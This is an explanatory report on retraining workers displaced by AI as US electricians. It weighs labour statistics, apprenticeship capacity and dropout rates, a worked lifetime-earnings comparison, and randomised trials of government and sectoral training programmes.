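# Retraining displaced office workers as electricians: whether it works and whether it would lower electricians' pay

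## The proposal, the objection and the basic numbers

Office and call-centre workers whose jobs AI may take over are often told to learn a skilled trade, and electrical work is the usual example. Electricians install, maintain and repair wiring, lighting and control systems in homes, businesses and factories. Most US electricians learn the trade through a four- or five-year apprenticeship that combines paid work with classroom instruction. People think the work is safe from AI mainly because it is physical.

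The recommendation raises two questions. The first is whether displaced workers (people who have lost established jobs because the work has gone, not because of poor performance) can become electricians in mid-career. The second is whether electricians' pay would remain attractive if many of these workers entered the trade at once.

### The case for the trades

Mike Rowe, a television host who funds scholarships for trade students, is probably the best-known American advocate. At an AI summit hosted by Senator Dave McCormick in July 2025, Rowe said that the country had spent 15 years telling children to learn to code, and that AI was now coming for the coders but not for welders or plumbers. "They're not coming for the electricians," he said, according to Axios' *Blue-collar revenge*.

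Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, has said that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and that there is far more demand for manual work than there are people who want to do it (Fortune, 2026). He is particularly worried about finding staff for data centres and factories. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in summer 2025, he complained that American education is built around the four-year college degree.

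Rowe and Farley were speaking mostly about what young people should choose, but Carrie Charles, who runs the staffing firm Broadstaff, had in mind people already laid off from technology companies. In *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K*, published in April, Angelo (2026) reported her argument that data-centre technicians do technical work without sitting at a desk all day, which makes the role "almost like a white-collar trade job" and a realistic change of career for someone from the tech industry. She also said electricians with specialised data-centre skills, such as liquid cooling and fibre cabling, can earn up to $300,000.

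Most electricians earn far less than $300,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, a profile in the official US careers handbook, only the best-paid tenth earned more than $108,510 in May 2025. But the strongest case for the proposal doesn't depend on $300,000 salaries. The same profile puts median pay at $63,190, against $50,980 for all occupations. Entering the trade also costs little, because a high school diploma is enough to start and apprentices earn a wage while they learn. And although AI displaced the office workers, it may increase demand for electricians, because data centres need wiring and the power grid needs upgrading to supply them.

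Several of the people making this case also need the workers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that people don't need a doctorate in computer science to take part in the AI build-out. Semafor observed that Nvidia, Meta and the investment company BlackRock are supporting manual workers partly because they need them to build AI infrastructure. Employers short of electricians benefit from every extra one, even if the added supply lowers pay. People deciding whether to retrain and electricians already in the trade have different interests from those employers.

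Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* points out that companies designed their trades programmes to fill labour shortages, not to absorb large numbers of displaced office workers.

### The objection that there is only one labour market

Office workers who lose their jobs look for other work, and if they all look in the same places, employers there can fill posts at lower pay. The best-known source for this objection is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an essay that the investment-research firm published on 22 February 2026 in the form of a memo written in June 2028. It is a scenario, not a forecast, as its preface states. In the imagined 2028, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. A product manager earning $180,000 a year is laid off, searches for six months and ends up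 driving for Uber on $45,000. A few hundred thousand people do something similar, and pay falls for existing drivers and service workers.

The trades do better than this in the memo itself, where openings in construction and other manual work stay fairly stable while office openings collapse, though real wages fall in both. The memo's co-author, the investor Alap Shah, extended the argument to manual work more generally in a podcast a few days later. Landymore's *If AI Causes an Office Job Wipeout, It’ll Cause Huge Problems* quotes his reasoning. Shah argues that if 5 percent of people lose their jobs within a couple of years and find no other office jobs, they will have to take gig work or manual work, and the pressure will then spread from office jobs to "the entire labor market."

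Shah gave a slightly different version on television, which Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported as a cut of 5 percent of white-collar workers within 18 months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) counted 170.3 million US jobs in 2025. If half are white-collar, which is Citrini's figure, even this smaller cut comes to about 4.3 million people, or five times the number of electricians. If one in fifty of those workers became electricians, that would be about 85,000 people.

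Krishan Guha, of the investment-research firm Evercore ISI, thought the scenario's conditions "extreme and improbable" and also disputed its conclusion about manual workers. In the reply that Landymore quoted, he accepted that some of them would suffer, either from new competition or because their white-collar customers had less to spend, but said others would gain. When AI makes one part of a product very cheap, people buy more of the product, and somebody still has to do the parts that AI cannot. For example, cheaper computing leads to more data centres, which have to be wired. Guha expected workers who can do such jobs to see large wage gains relative to other workers.

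Shah's argument is about the supply of electricians and Guha's is about demand for their work, so both could be right, and the outcome for pay depends on which effect is larger. Citrini Research lists home renovation among the things high earners spend money on, and the squeezed households it describes put off home maintenance to keep up with the mortgage. Electricians could therefore lose income in a white-collar slump even if no office workers retrained.

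The Uber example also fits electrical work poorly. A laid-off product manager can start driving almost at once, whereas a new electrician needs years of training and, in most states, a licence. Those requirements slow any rush into the trade, which protects current electricians' pay but also keeps displaced workers out. Making the move easier would make the advice more useful to each person who takes it but increase the risk to pay, so the two questions have to be answered together.

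### Are exposed workers losing their jobs?

Both arguments assume a large displacement, which may not happen. Researchers usually begin with AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five existing measures. Three are theoretical, and two of those rest on judgments of whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The remaining two measures use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The bureau ranked every occupation on each measure, combined the ranks and sorted the occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high".

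An occupation can be highly exposed to AI without losing jobs. A tool that halves the time a task takes may let an employer cut staff, or it may make the service so cheap that customers want much more of it. TechInformed noted that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" group, but official projections show employment over ten years falling by 5 percent for customer service representatives and growing by nearly 4 percent for web developers. The ranking is also out of date, since its theoretical measures assume AI as it stood in mid-2023 at the latest.

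Actual employment figures are more informative, and they are mixed. Bloomberg's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations officially flagged as exposed fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8 percent. Call-centre and similar work did much worse. The Daily Herald reported that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent.

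The most detailed evidence comes from a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment with its level in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, there were now 89 in the most exposed groups and 110 in the others. The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap between 89 and 110. It is a relative fall, so it does not mean that a fifth of young programmers were dismissed.

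A year earlier the same gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole sample. Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that departures rose. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes the same contrast within single occupations, with employment of older software developers and older customer service representatives holding steady or growing while that of their youngest colleagues fell. There is reason for caution about the figures for experienced workers and overall employment, because the main sample contains only firms that stayed in business throughout and so misses jobs lost when firms closed.

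It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and when they account for rising interest rates or remote work, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. On whether AI is the cause, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively."

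Company announcements are even weaker evidence. Employers cited AI when announcing more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, but Landymore cautioned that some of these may be "AI washing", where a firm makes cuts for financial reasons and attributes them to AI. Angelo reported that some economists suspect the same of the big technology layoffs of 2026.

So far, the payroll data mostly show young people not getting a first job in an exposed occupation. They do not yet show large numbers of experienced workers losing such jobs, although the advice to retrain is aimed chiefly at those workers. Becoming an electrician is a much smaller step for young people, because they have no established salary to give up.

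### Jobs, pay and openings

Official statistics split coding between two occupations. Software developers design programs and usually write them too, while computer programmers mainly turn other people's designs into code. There are about 14 developers for every programmer. The figures for developers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. That profile gives openings only for developers and testers together (106,100 a year), so the number for developers alone comes from Wagedex, a website that republishes the official data. The job count and projections for programmers come from the older edition of the Bureau's *Computer Programmers*, which starts from 2024. Call-centre workers fall under the Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives*, a broader category that also includes staff at shops, banks and insurers.

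| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | Projected openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | $63,190 | +9% | 72,700 |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | $135,980 | +10% | 95,300 |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 (2024) | $100,390 | −6% (2024–34) | 5,500 (2024–34) |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | −5% | 289,500 |

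Whether becoming an electrician would raise an office worker's pay depends on their previous job. At the median, a customer service representative would earn 41 percent more, a programmer over a third less, and a software developer less than half as much. These comparisons use the median for electricians of all experience levels, and apprentices earn less than fully trained electricians.

The three office occupations together employ about 4.5 million people, so if 1 percent of them became electricians, the trade would grow by more than 5 percent.

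Advocates often quote the figure of 72,700 openings a year, or the 81,000 from the previous edition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an opening whenever an occupation grows and whenever somebody retires, leaves the workforce or changes occupation, but not when an electrician moves from one contractor to another. The projected growth is 75,900 jobs over the decade, or about 7,600 a year, so roughly nine in ten openings replace somebody who has left. School leavers, helpers and other ordinary entrants already fill most of these every year, so far fewer than 72,700 are left for additional newcomers. The effect on pay depends on the inflow, which is the number of entrants beyond those who would have joined the occupation anyway, as a percentage of the people working in it. For electricians, an inflow of 1 percent is about 8,200 people.

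An occupation can also shrink without mass dismissals, because employers can often choose not to replace some of the workers who leave. Customer service is projected to lose about 14,000 jobs a year but still have 289,500 openings a year, all of them to replace departing workers.

All of these projections assume that technology changes at roughly its past pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that it did not design its methods to capture extremely rapid technological change. That could matter a lot in customer service, which lost nearly as many jobs in the year to May 2025 as the 141,800 it is projected to lose over the following ten years.

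### Why extra workers can lower a wage

In a hypothetical town, 100 electricians all have work at $30 an hour, which is close to the national median. Ten more people then qualify. Local contractors want only 100 electricians at $30, so the newcomers can get work only by accepting less, and contractors then have little reason to keep paying everyone else $30. As pay gradually falls, so does the price of electrical work. Homeowners go ahead with rewiring that had seemed too expensive, and contractors bid for smaller jobs, which creates work for more electricians.

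How far pay has to fall depends on how strongly employers respond to lower wages. The elasticity of labour demand is the percentage by which employers increase the number of workers they want when the wage falls by one percent. If the elasticity is 1, pay must drop by about 10 percent, to $27, before contractors will employ all 110 workers. If it is 2, a drop of about 5 percent, to $28.50, is enough.

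Workers also respond to lower pay. Some electricians retire early or change occupations, and some young people who would have applied for an apprenticeship choose something else. The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in the occupation falls when its wage falls by one percent. If both elasticities are 1, pay needs to fall only to about $28.50, because at that wage contractors want about five more electricians and about five of the 110 leave the trade. However, some of those who leave may be incumbents, the people who were working there before the newcomers arrived.

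All this assumes that nothing else in the town changes. If a data centre opened in the same year and contractors wanted 110 electricians at $30, all ten newcomers would find work and nobody's pay would fall. The original 100 might still be worse off than they would have been without the newcomers, because contractors competing for only 100 electricians would have raised pay.

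## How a mid-career worker becomes an electrician, and what it costs

### From application to licence

Non-union ("merit shop") contractors run some electrical apprenticeships. The main union programmes are joint ventures between the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) and the National Electrical Contractors Association (NECA). According to the electrical training ALLIANCE's *Apprenticeship Training*, applicants to the union programmes must pass an aptitude test and usually have to be at least 18, drug free and educated to high school level, with a year of algebra.

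Few office workers would find the entrance test hard. AEJATC, a local joint programme, tests mathematics, algebra and reading comprehension and accepts a score of five out of nine, according to its guide *Which Program is Right for Me?*. The application dates may be more of a nuisance. The Los Angeles County Electrical Training Institute's notice *Electrical Apprenticeship Opportunities in Los Angeles & Orange Counties* lists April, July and October as the only months in 2026 when people can apply.

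Apprentices typically do 2,000 hours of paid work a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AEJATC's programme takes four years, with at least 8,000 hours on the job and 720 in class, and holds classes one day every other week. Nicholas Bowman, an apprentice in Newport News, Virginia, goes to class two nights a week instead, according to *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026). Apprentices study electrical theory, blueprint reading, mathematics, safety and the electrical code.

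People who complete the programme become journey-level electricians, who may work without supervision, subject to state or local licensing. Most states require a licence, and candidates must pass a test on the National Electrical Code and on state and local codes to get one. Other requirements vary by state. Gap Letter's *License To Build* describes much the same process in nearly every building trade, in which workers complete supervised hours, pass a state exam and, in some cases, go on to the higher rank of master.

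Military or construction workers who have done electrical work may qualify for a shorter apprenticeship, and technical school graduates usually get some credit. AEJATC will review diplomas in electrical wiring from other schools. None of these rules covers office work, so a developer with 15 years' experience would normally start at the same level as an 18-year-old.

People who don't get a place can sometimes start as an electrician's helper and apply again later. AEJATC also has an alternative route with no aptitude test and no experience requirement. Pay starts at $16 an hour, and the training takes at least 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Applicants with documented experience can enter at a higher level. Some contractors train their own staff outside the recognised apprenticeship system.

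### How many people the system can train

About 135,000 to 144,000 people are training as electricians in US apprenticeships, or roughly one for every six electricians. The lower figure is calculated from Independent Electrical Contractors' *IEC Celebrates National Apprenticeship Week, Supports Efforts To Modernize Apprenticeship System*, which puts the number of non-union electrical apprentices in 2025 at 67,670, or half of the total. The higher figure is calculated from written testimony to Congress by Natasha Sherwood, the association's director of workforce development, who said its 21,605 apprentices were 15 percent of all electrical apprentices.

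To keep that many people in four- or five-year programmes, 27,000 to 36,000 have to start each year, and more because some people drop out. An inflow of 1 percent, or about 8,200 people, would therefore need roughly a quarter of a year's places. The 85,000 newcomers in the illustration based on Alap Shah's scenario would fill every place for two to three years.

NECA told Fore that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from roughly 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of openings. If union programmes train half of all apprentices, they need about 13,500 to 17,000 new apprentices a year, which means seven to nine applications per place. An applicant's odds are probably better than that, because some people apply to several programmes and dropouts free up places.

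Short courses can have even more applicants per place. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026) confirmed in June 2026 that the company's LevelUp programme had drawn 35,000 applications in its first seven days, and *A 5-week course and a guaranteed job* (Munis, 2026) reported that it had 1,000 openings. But LevelUp is a free four-week course for fibre technicians, who install the optical cables in data centres, and it doesn't train electricians. The applications are strong evidence that free, fast training appeals to people, but much weaker evidence of how many would commit to a five-year apprenticeship.

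Meta's follow-up programme, America's Workforce Academy, lasts five weeks and guarantees graduates a job. They leave with a construction-industry credential but not journey-level status. Munis cites average pay of $54,031 for data-centre technicians and $57,818 for fibre technicians, both from the jobs site ZipRecruiter. Those averages are below the median for electricians, but a displaced worker could reach them years sooner.

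Sources disagree about why there aren't more apprenticeships. Gap Letter argues that there are enough courses and interested young people, and that licensing is the bottleneck, because newcomers need so many supervised hours before they can earn a reasonable living on their own. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* blames public policy, including state agencies that refuse to approve non-union programmes. The association represents non-union contractors, so it has an interest in that explanation. Under either explanation, an apprentice needs a contractor with enough work to employ one and experienced staff to supervise, so adding classrooms at a training college doesn't by itself create apprenticeships.

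The system can grow, though. The same association counts over 60 percent more non-union apprentices across all construction trades than in 2020, and about 20 percent more in union programmes. JFF's *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* reports that growth across all occupations is levelling off, with a little over 300,000 people starting each year.

Union programmes may be better than non-union ones. According to Midwest Economic Policy Institute figures published by WisBusiness, union construction programmes in Wisconsin spend $7,500 a year on each apprentice and their graduates earn $41 an hour, while non-union programmes spend $1,200 and their graduates earn $27. These figures come from the union side of the argument and cover every construction trade, not just electrical work. Part of the pay gap could reflect who gets into union programmes and where the jobs are. Still,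 a displaced worker who takes a non-union place because it is available sooner may end up earning less.

The association also says America needs 80,000 "net new" electricians a year. That is about ten times the officially projected growth, so the association seems to have included replacements for departing electricians.

### How many apprentices finish

*Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32 percent of union apprentices training as inside wiremen, the electricians who work on commercial and industrial buildings, drop out. The study surveyed 2,011 current apprentices and 149 who had left, mostly in their first or second year. Low wages were the main reason people gave for leaving.

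In the survey, 37 percent of apprentices said they had started without a realistic understanding of electrical work, and 41 percent hadn't known that the amount of work rises and falls with the business cycle. Among those who left, people aged 25 or over and people with some college education were less likely to say they had understood the job beforehand. That group is small, but it is the one that most resembles displaced office workers. Support on the job also seems to matter. Of current apprentices, 76 percent had a supportive mentor at work, compared with 49 percent of those who left.

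Dropout is higher across construction as a whole. Srikanth, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, followed 335,212 apprentices who started between 2013 and 2023. By the end of the period, 40.1 percent had left early, 24.8 percent had finished and 35.0 percent were still training. The 24.8 percent is sometimes quoted as a completion rate, but it is too low because many of those still training will finish. Among apprentices whose training had ended, 62 percent had left early. That figure overstates dropout because apprentices who quit tend to do so in the first couple of years, so recent starters had had time to quit but not to finish.

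A fairer way to measure completion is to follow everyone who starts in the same year. Social Finance's *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention* followed everyone who began an apprenticeship in 2017, in any occupation, and found that 46.8 percent had finished within six years. It seems reasonable to guess that about two-thirds of electrical apprentices in union programmes finish, and a smaller share of those in other programmes. In the construction data, non-union apprentices had 1.77 times the odds of leaving early that union apprentices had.

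Starting in mid-career is not unusual. Of the construction apprentices, 54.4 percent were aged 25 to 54, and in an Aspen Institute study reported by Construction Dive, apprentices who started between 25 and 34 finished more often than those who came straight from high school. But only 0.6 percent of the apprentices, or 2,084 people, had a bachelor's degree, according to the study's supplemental table. These completion rates therefore describe people who mostly came from other manual or service jobs or from school. Former software developers might find the theory easier and the pay harder to accept, and nobody knows whether they would do better or worse overall.

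Relatively few people reach journey level through apprenticeships each year. Contractor reported an Associated Builders and Contractors estimate of 40,000 completions among about 324,000 construction apprentices in 2025. If electrical apprentices finish at the same rate, about 17,000 or 18,000 reach journey level each year, equal to 2 percent of the electricians already working. A rush of office workers into apprenticeships in 2027 would produce few fully qualified electricians before 2031.

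### Two workers aged 40

Whether the move pays depends on what the person would earn otherwise. Suppose a software developer and a call-centre agent both lose their jobs at 40 and plan to work until 65. The developer was earning $135,980 a year and the agent $44,770, the official medians for their occupations. Either can start an apprenticeship immediately. If they stay in office work, they might find a similar job right away at 20 percent less pay, or they might find that job only after two years without work.

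The apprentice's pay in this example follows AEJATC's scale, which starts at $17.71 an hour and has five levels of 1,600 hours each. The calculation assumes equal raises between levels and, after the last level, the national median wage for electricians, $30.38 an hour. It leaves out taxes, benefits, overtime, inflation and later raises in all three occupations. The 20 percent pay cut and the two years without work are assumptions, not forecasts.

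| Age | Electrician | Developer: lower-paid job | Developer: two years without work first | Agent: lower-paid job | Agent: two years without work first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $36,400 | $108,800 | $0 | $35,800 | $0 |
| 41 | $42,500 | $108,800 | $0 | $35,800 | $0 |
| 42 | $48,600 | $108,800 | $108,800 | $35,800 | $35,800 |
| 43 | $54,700 | $108,800 | $108,800 | $35,800 | $35,800 |
| 44 to 64, each year | $63,200 | $108,800 | $108,800 | $35,800 | $35,800 |
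| Total by 65 | $1,509,000 | $2,720,000 | $2,502,000 | $895,000 | $824,000 |

Even in the first year, the agent earns slightly more as an apprentice than in the lower-paid office job, and by age 65 is about $614,000 ahead. Compared with two years of unemployment, the gain is $685,000. If the old job had survived at full pay, the agent would still have caught up during the fourth year.

A developer who retrains as an electrician never catches up with what the lower-paid office job would have paid. The gap is $72,000 in the first year and $1.2 million by age 65. Retraining still comes out behind if the developer would otherwise have spent two years out of work before taking an office job at $108,800. The apprentice earns $79,000 in those two years, but that lead disappears during the fourth year. The developer would have to be out of work for about 11 years before the apprenticeship came out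 ahead.

Over the 25 years, the electrician earns an average of about $60,400 a year. Retraining leaves a worker financially better off only if their next office job would pay less than that. Their old salary matters only as a guide to what the next job would pay. For the developer to break even by retraining, the alternative would have to be office work at a permanent pay cut of about 56 percent.

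The agent would still gain from a lower-paying apprenticeship, but later. STLEJATC's *Apprenticeship Program* describes a five-year programme that starts apprentices on 40 percent of the journey-level wage and gives them a raise every 1,000 hours. If the raises were equal and led to the same national median wage, the agent would earn about $26,100 in the first year. The apprenticeship would overtake the lower-paid office job in the fourth year and the old salary in the seventh. On AEJATC's pay scale, waiting a year without pay for a place would delay the agent's break-even point against the lower-paid job from the first year to the fifth.

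The answer for the developer also changes in the best-paid areas. Fore reported that at IBEW Local 26, near Washington, D.C., apprentices start at about $26 an hour and journey-level electricians earn about $59.50. If the apprenticeship takes five years and raises are equal each year, the developer would catch up with the lower-paid office job at about age 55. However, $59.50 an hour is nearly $124,000 for a full year, well within the range of the best-paid tenth of electricians nationally. Developers in that area may well earn more than the national median too.

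This assumes that both people finish the apprenticeship. If the developer leaves after two years and takes the lower-paid office job, the attempt will have cost about $139,000 in earnings, whereas the agent would be about $7,000 ahead. The apprenticeship is therefore fairly safe for the agent to try, but the developer would need to be much surer of finishing before starting.

The totals also leave out what apprentices spend early on books, tools, tuition, union fees and travel. At AEJATC, payment for each year's learning materials is due six weeks before classes begin. In the survey by Rege and colleagues, more than 40 percent of current apprentices said they had low wages, high start-up costs and little or no savings. More than half had trouble affording travel. A developer with a mortgage based on a $136,000 salary could run out of money on $36,400 long before the lifetime comparison mattered.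 Kiplinger makes a similar point about professionals whose household budgets were built around six-figure pay.

### The physical work, and Smith's warning

Electricians stand and kneel for long periods, sometimes in cramped spaces or at great heights, and they may have to lift components weighing up to 50 pounds. They need good colour vision because they identify wires by colour. On outdoor jobs, they work in heat, cold and rain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists shocks, falls and burns among the common injuries and notes that accidents can be fatal.

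The earnings example assumes both people do this work until 65, which may be too hopeful. If physical problems forced the agent to stop working at 60, with no earnings afterwards, the retrained agent's total earnings would fall to about $1.19 million, still slightly more than the $1.12 million from staying in the call-centre job until 65. This comparison excludes the pain and the medical bills.

Jesse Smith, a tradesman who was an apprentice more than 30 years ago, thinks office workers underestimate the risk of injury. In *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (2026), he describes breaking both heels in a construction accident at 20, when doctors were unsure whether the damage would be permanent. He argues that in many trades the risk is part of the task itself, so the dangerous thing a worker does most often is the one most likely to injure or kill them. Nearly every tradesperson knows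 somebody who has missed months of work through injury, but people who have spent their lives in offices usually don't, so the risk isn't vivid to them.

This is a convincing argument about what people notice, but a weaker measure of the danger to electricians. Smith's examples of deadly work are roofing, ironwork, tree surgery and power-line work, and official statistics count power-line workers separately from electricians. Someone wiring an office building also risks falls and shocks, but not necessarily at the same rate.

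Smith also complains that office workers see fine distinctions of pay and status among office jobs but almost none among manual ones. They know that a McKinsey partner and a bank teller lead different lives, yet they talk about "the trades" as if every job in them paid six figures. He points out that the typical manual worker isn't in a skilled trade and is more likely to be delivering parcels for about $40,000 a year.

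The official figures support his point even within electrical work. Median pay in May 2025 was $79,820 for electricians in government and $74,550 in manufacturing, but $61,570 at electrical contractors, which employ two-thirds of the trade. The median was $57,760 for those working through employment agencies and similar firms. A newcomer will most likely work for a contractor, and the $59.50 an hour at Local 26 is a poor guide to what a newcomer will earn there.

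Smith also argues that college graduates still earn more than people without degrees, and that much of the difference comes from the degree itself. This is a good reason for an 18-year-old to think twice about skipping college, but it matters less to a displaced 40-year-old developer, who already has a degree and needs to know what they can earn with it from now on.

Construction work is also less steady than most office jobs. Data centres need up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and far fewer once they open, so electricians may have to travel to the next project or wait for one. During the 2008 recession, nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members was out of work, according to Fore. Most current apprentices in the survey by Rege and colleagues had not been through repeated layoffs, but they were training during a boom. Apprentices who are out of work in a slump lose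 wages and also take longer to earn raises and qualify, because both depend on hours worked.

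## Randomised trials of retraining

The comparison of the two 40-year-olds assumed that retraining works, meaning that the person qualifies, finds a job as an electrician and earns the going rate. It is hard to tell how often that happens by looking at people who have retrained, because they may differ from those who haven't in ways that also affect their earnings. Economists call this problem selection bias. People who sign up for a course may be more determined or have more savings to live on, and might have earned more than others even without it. Or they may sign up because their other prospects are worse.

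Random assignment deals with the problem because, if a lottery decides which applicants can enter a programme, the winners and losers differ only by chance at the start. A large gap in their later earnings therefore probably comes from the programme. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. They also count every lottery winner, including those who never turn up, because leaving them out would mean comparing the keener members of one group with everyone in the other.

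### Courses paid for by the government

The US government funds most of its job-search help and retraining under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). The best trial evidence comes from very similar programmes under its predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a trial in which the research firm Mathematica enrolled about 35,000 jobseekers between November 2011 and April 2013, in 28 areas it picked at random to represent the country. Some were displaced workers, and others came through a programme open to any adult.

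A lottery put each person in one of three groups. The first could use only the core services that job centres offer to everyone, such as a resource room for job searches. The second could also get "intensive services", mainly one-to-one help from staff. The third could get all of this and apply for government-funded training. These limits lasted 15 months.

Access to funded training did not detectably raise earnings. Over 30 months, people who could apply for it reported earning $39,528 on average, compared with $43,211 for those who could get staff help but not funded training. In a federal earnings database covering 36 months, the averages were $46,509 and $47,960. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among displaced workers in the database, those with access to training had quarterly earnings of $5,900, compared with $5,374 for those without it, but this difference was not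 statistically significant either.

Staff help did better, with people who could get it earning $7,133 more than the core-services group in the survey and $3,296 more in the database. That is a surprisingly large gain from an average of 27 extra minutes of one-to-one help, even with the workshops and assessments that went with it. The smaller difference was also not statistically significant under the stricter test Mathematica used to account for making several comparisons.

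The finding on training is weaker than it looks, because the lottery had little effect on how many people trained. Fifty percent of the group with access to government money took some training, but so did 41 percent of the group without it, many of whom paid for courses themselves or found another funder. The trial therefore tested the effect of only nine extra trainees per hundred people. In the third year, the database showed the group with access earning $149 a quarter more on average. If those nine people accounted for the whole difference, each was earning about $6,600 a year more because of training. The same arithmetic applied to the last quarter of the survey gives each of them a loss of about $8,500 a year, so the trial can't show whether training was a very good investment or a very bad one.

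The trial also tested short courses, which are quite unlike apprenticeships. People who finished a course typically took about five months, and the median training voucher was worth $3,000. Truck driving and health care were the most popular subjects. Only 41 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation then found a job in it. Apprentices already have a job in the occupation and are paid while they train, whereas Mathematica found that most of the cost of training was the wages people gave up while on a course. Unemployment of around 8 percent in 2012 and the lowest programme funding in more than a decade may also have affected the results.

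### Training designed with employers

Sectoral training programmes have done much better in trials. They train people for jobs in one industry that is hiring, design the training with employers, and usually screen applicants and help them find work afterwards.

Per Scholas, a non-profit that began in the Bronx, trains people for jobs such as help-desk technician. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures describes two trials of this training in its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through full-time courses at community colleges. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022) covers a trial in which participants trained for nursing and other health-care jobs. Arnold Ventures paid for some of the long-term follow-up at both programmes.

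| Trial | People randomised | Training | Average annual earnings, programme group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, first trial | 443 | IT, 15 weeks | Year 2: $19,343 and $14,680 |
| Per Scholas, second trial (2011–13) | 700 | IT, 15 weeks | Year 7: $40,928 and $35,806; year 10: $44,765 and $42,794 |
| Project QUEST (2006–08) | 410 | Health care, 23 months on average | Year 9: $34,934 and $29,208; year 11: $35,500 and $30,884 |

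Project QUEST raised participants' earnings by $5,726 a year, or 20 percent, nine years after enrolment. A later follow-up to year 14 still found a gain of about $6,000 a year, although Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024) notes that the results for the last two years were not statistically significant. CLEAR's *Eleven Year Gains* (2026), a review by the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, rates the trial's quality as high but warns that the researchers tested many related outcomes, which makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance. This is less of a concern for year-nine earnings, which the researchers had named in advance as one of their two main outcomes.

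At Per Scholas, the earnings gap in the second trial was 15 percent in year eight but 5 percent in year ten, when it was no longer statistically significant. The decline could be real or could be noise, since people's earnings spread out over time, which makes small effects harder to detect. AI is an unlikely cause, because year ten ended by mid-2023 at the latest.

Both programmes cost much less than participants gained in earnings. Per Scholas cost $5,754 per participant in 2013 (about $8,000 now), and participants earned about $42,000 more than the control group over ten years. Project QUEST cost about $14,400 per participant in 2022 dollars, or $16,244 according to the San Antonio Report. Over the first 11 years, participants' extra earnings exceeded the combined cost of the programme and their additional college courses by $17,416.

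Other providers have found these results hard to match. The second Per Scholas trial was part of WorkAdvance, a larger trial in which four organisations enrolled 2,564 people and used the same model, including career coaching after participants had found work. After two years, participants were earning an average of 14 percent more, or nearly $2,000 a year, according to PR Newswire's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings*. However, there was no gain at one of the four sites.

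MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* reports that by year seven only Per Scholas still had a statistically significant effect on average earnings. The other three organisations trained people for environmental remediation in Brooklyn, transport and manufacturing in Tulsa, and health care and manufacturing in Ohio. The programmes in Brooklyn and Ohio did increase the share of people earning at least $40,000. A gain that isn't statistically significant may also still be real. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study* describes the effects at the other three sites about a year earlier as positive but smaller than at Per Scholas.

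Mark Elliott, who co-wrote the Project QUEST studies, told the San Antonio Report that only five or six organisations in the United States had ever shown significant earnings gains in an evaluation this rigorous.

### What seems to produce the gains

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the trials and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent after training. In WorkAdvance, the gains came from moving people into better-paid jobs in higher-paying industries, not only from getting more of them into work. Similarly, from year five onwards, Per Scholas participants were no more likely than the control group to have a job, but until year eight their jobs paid noticeably more.

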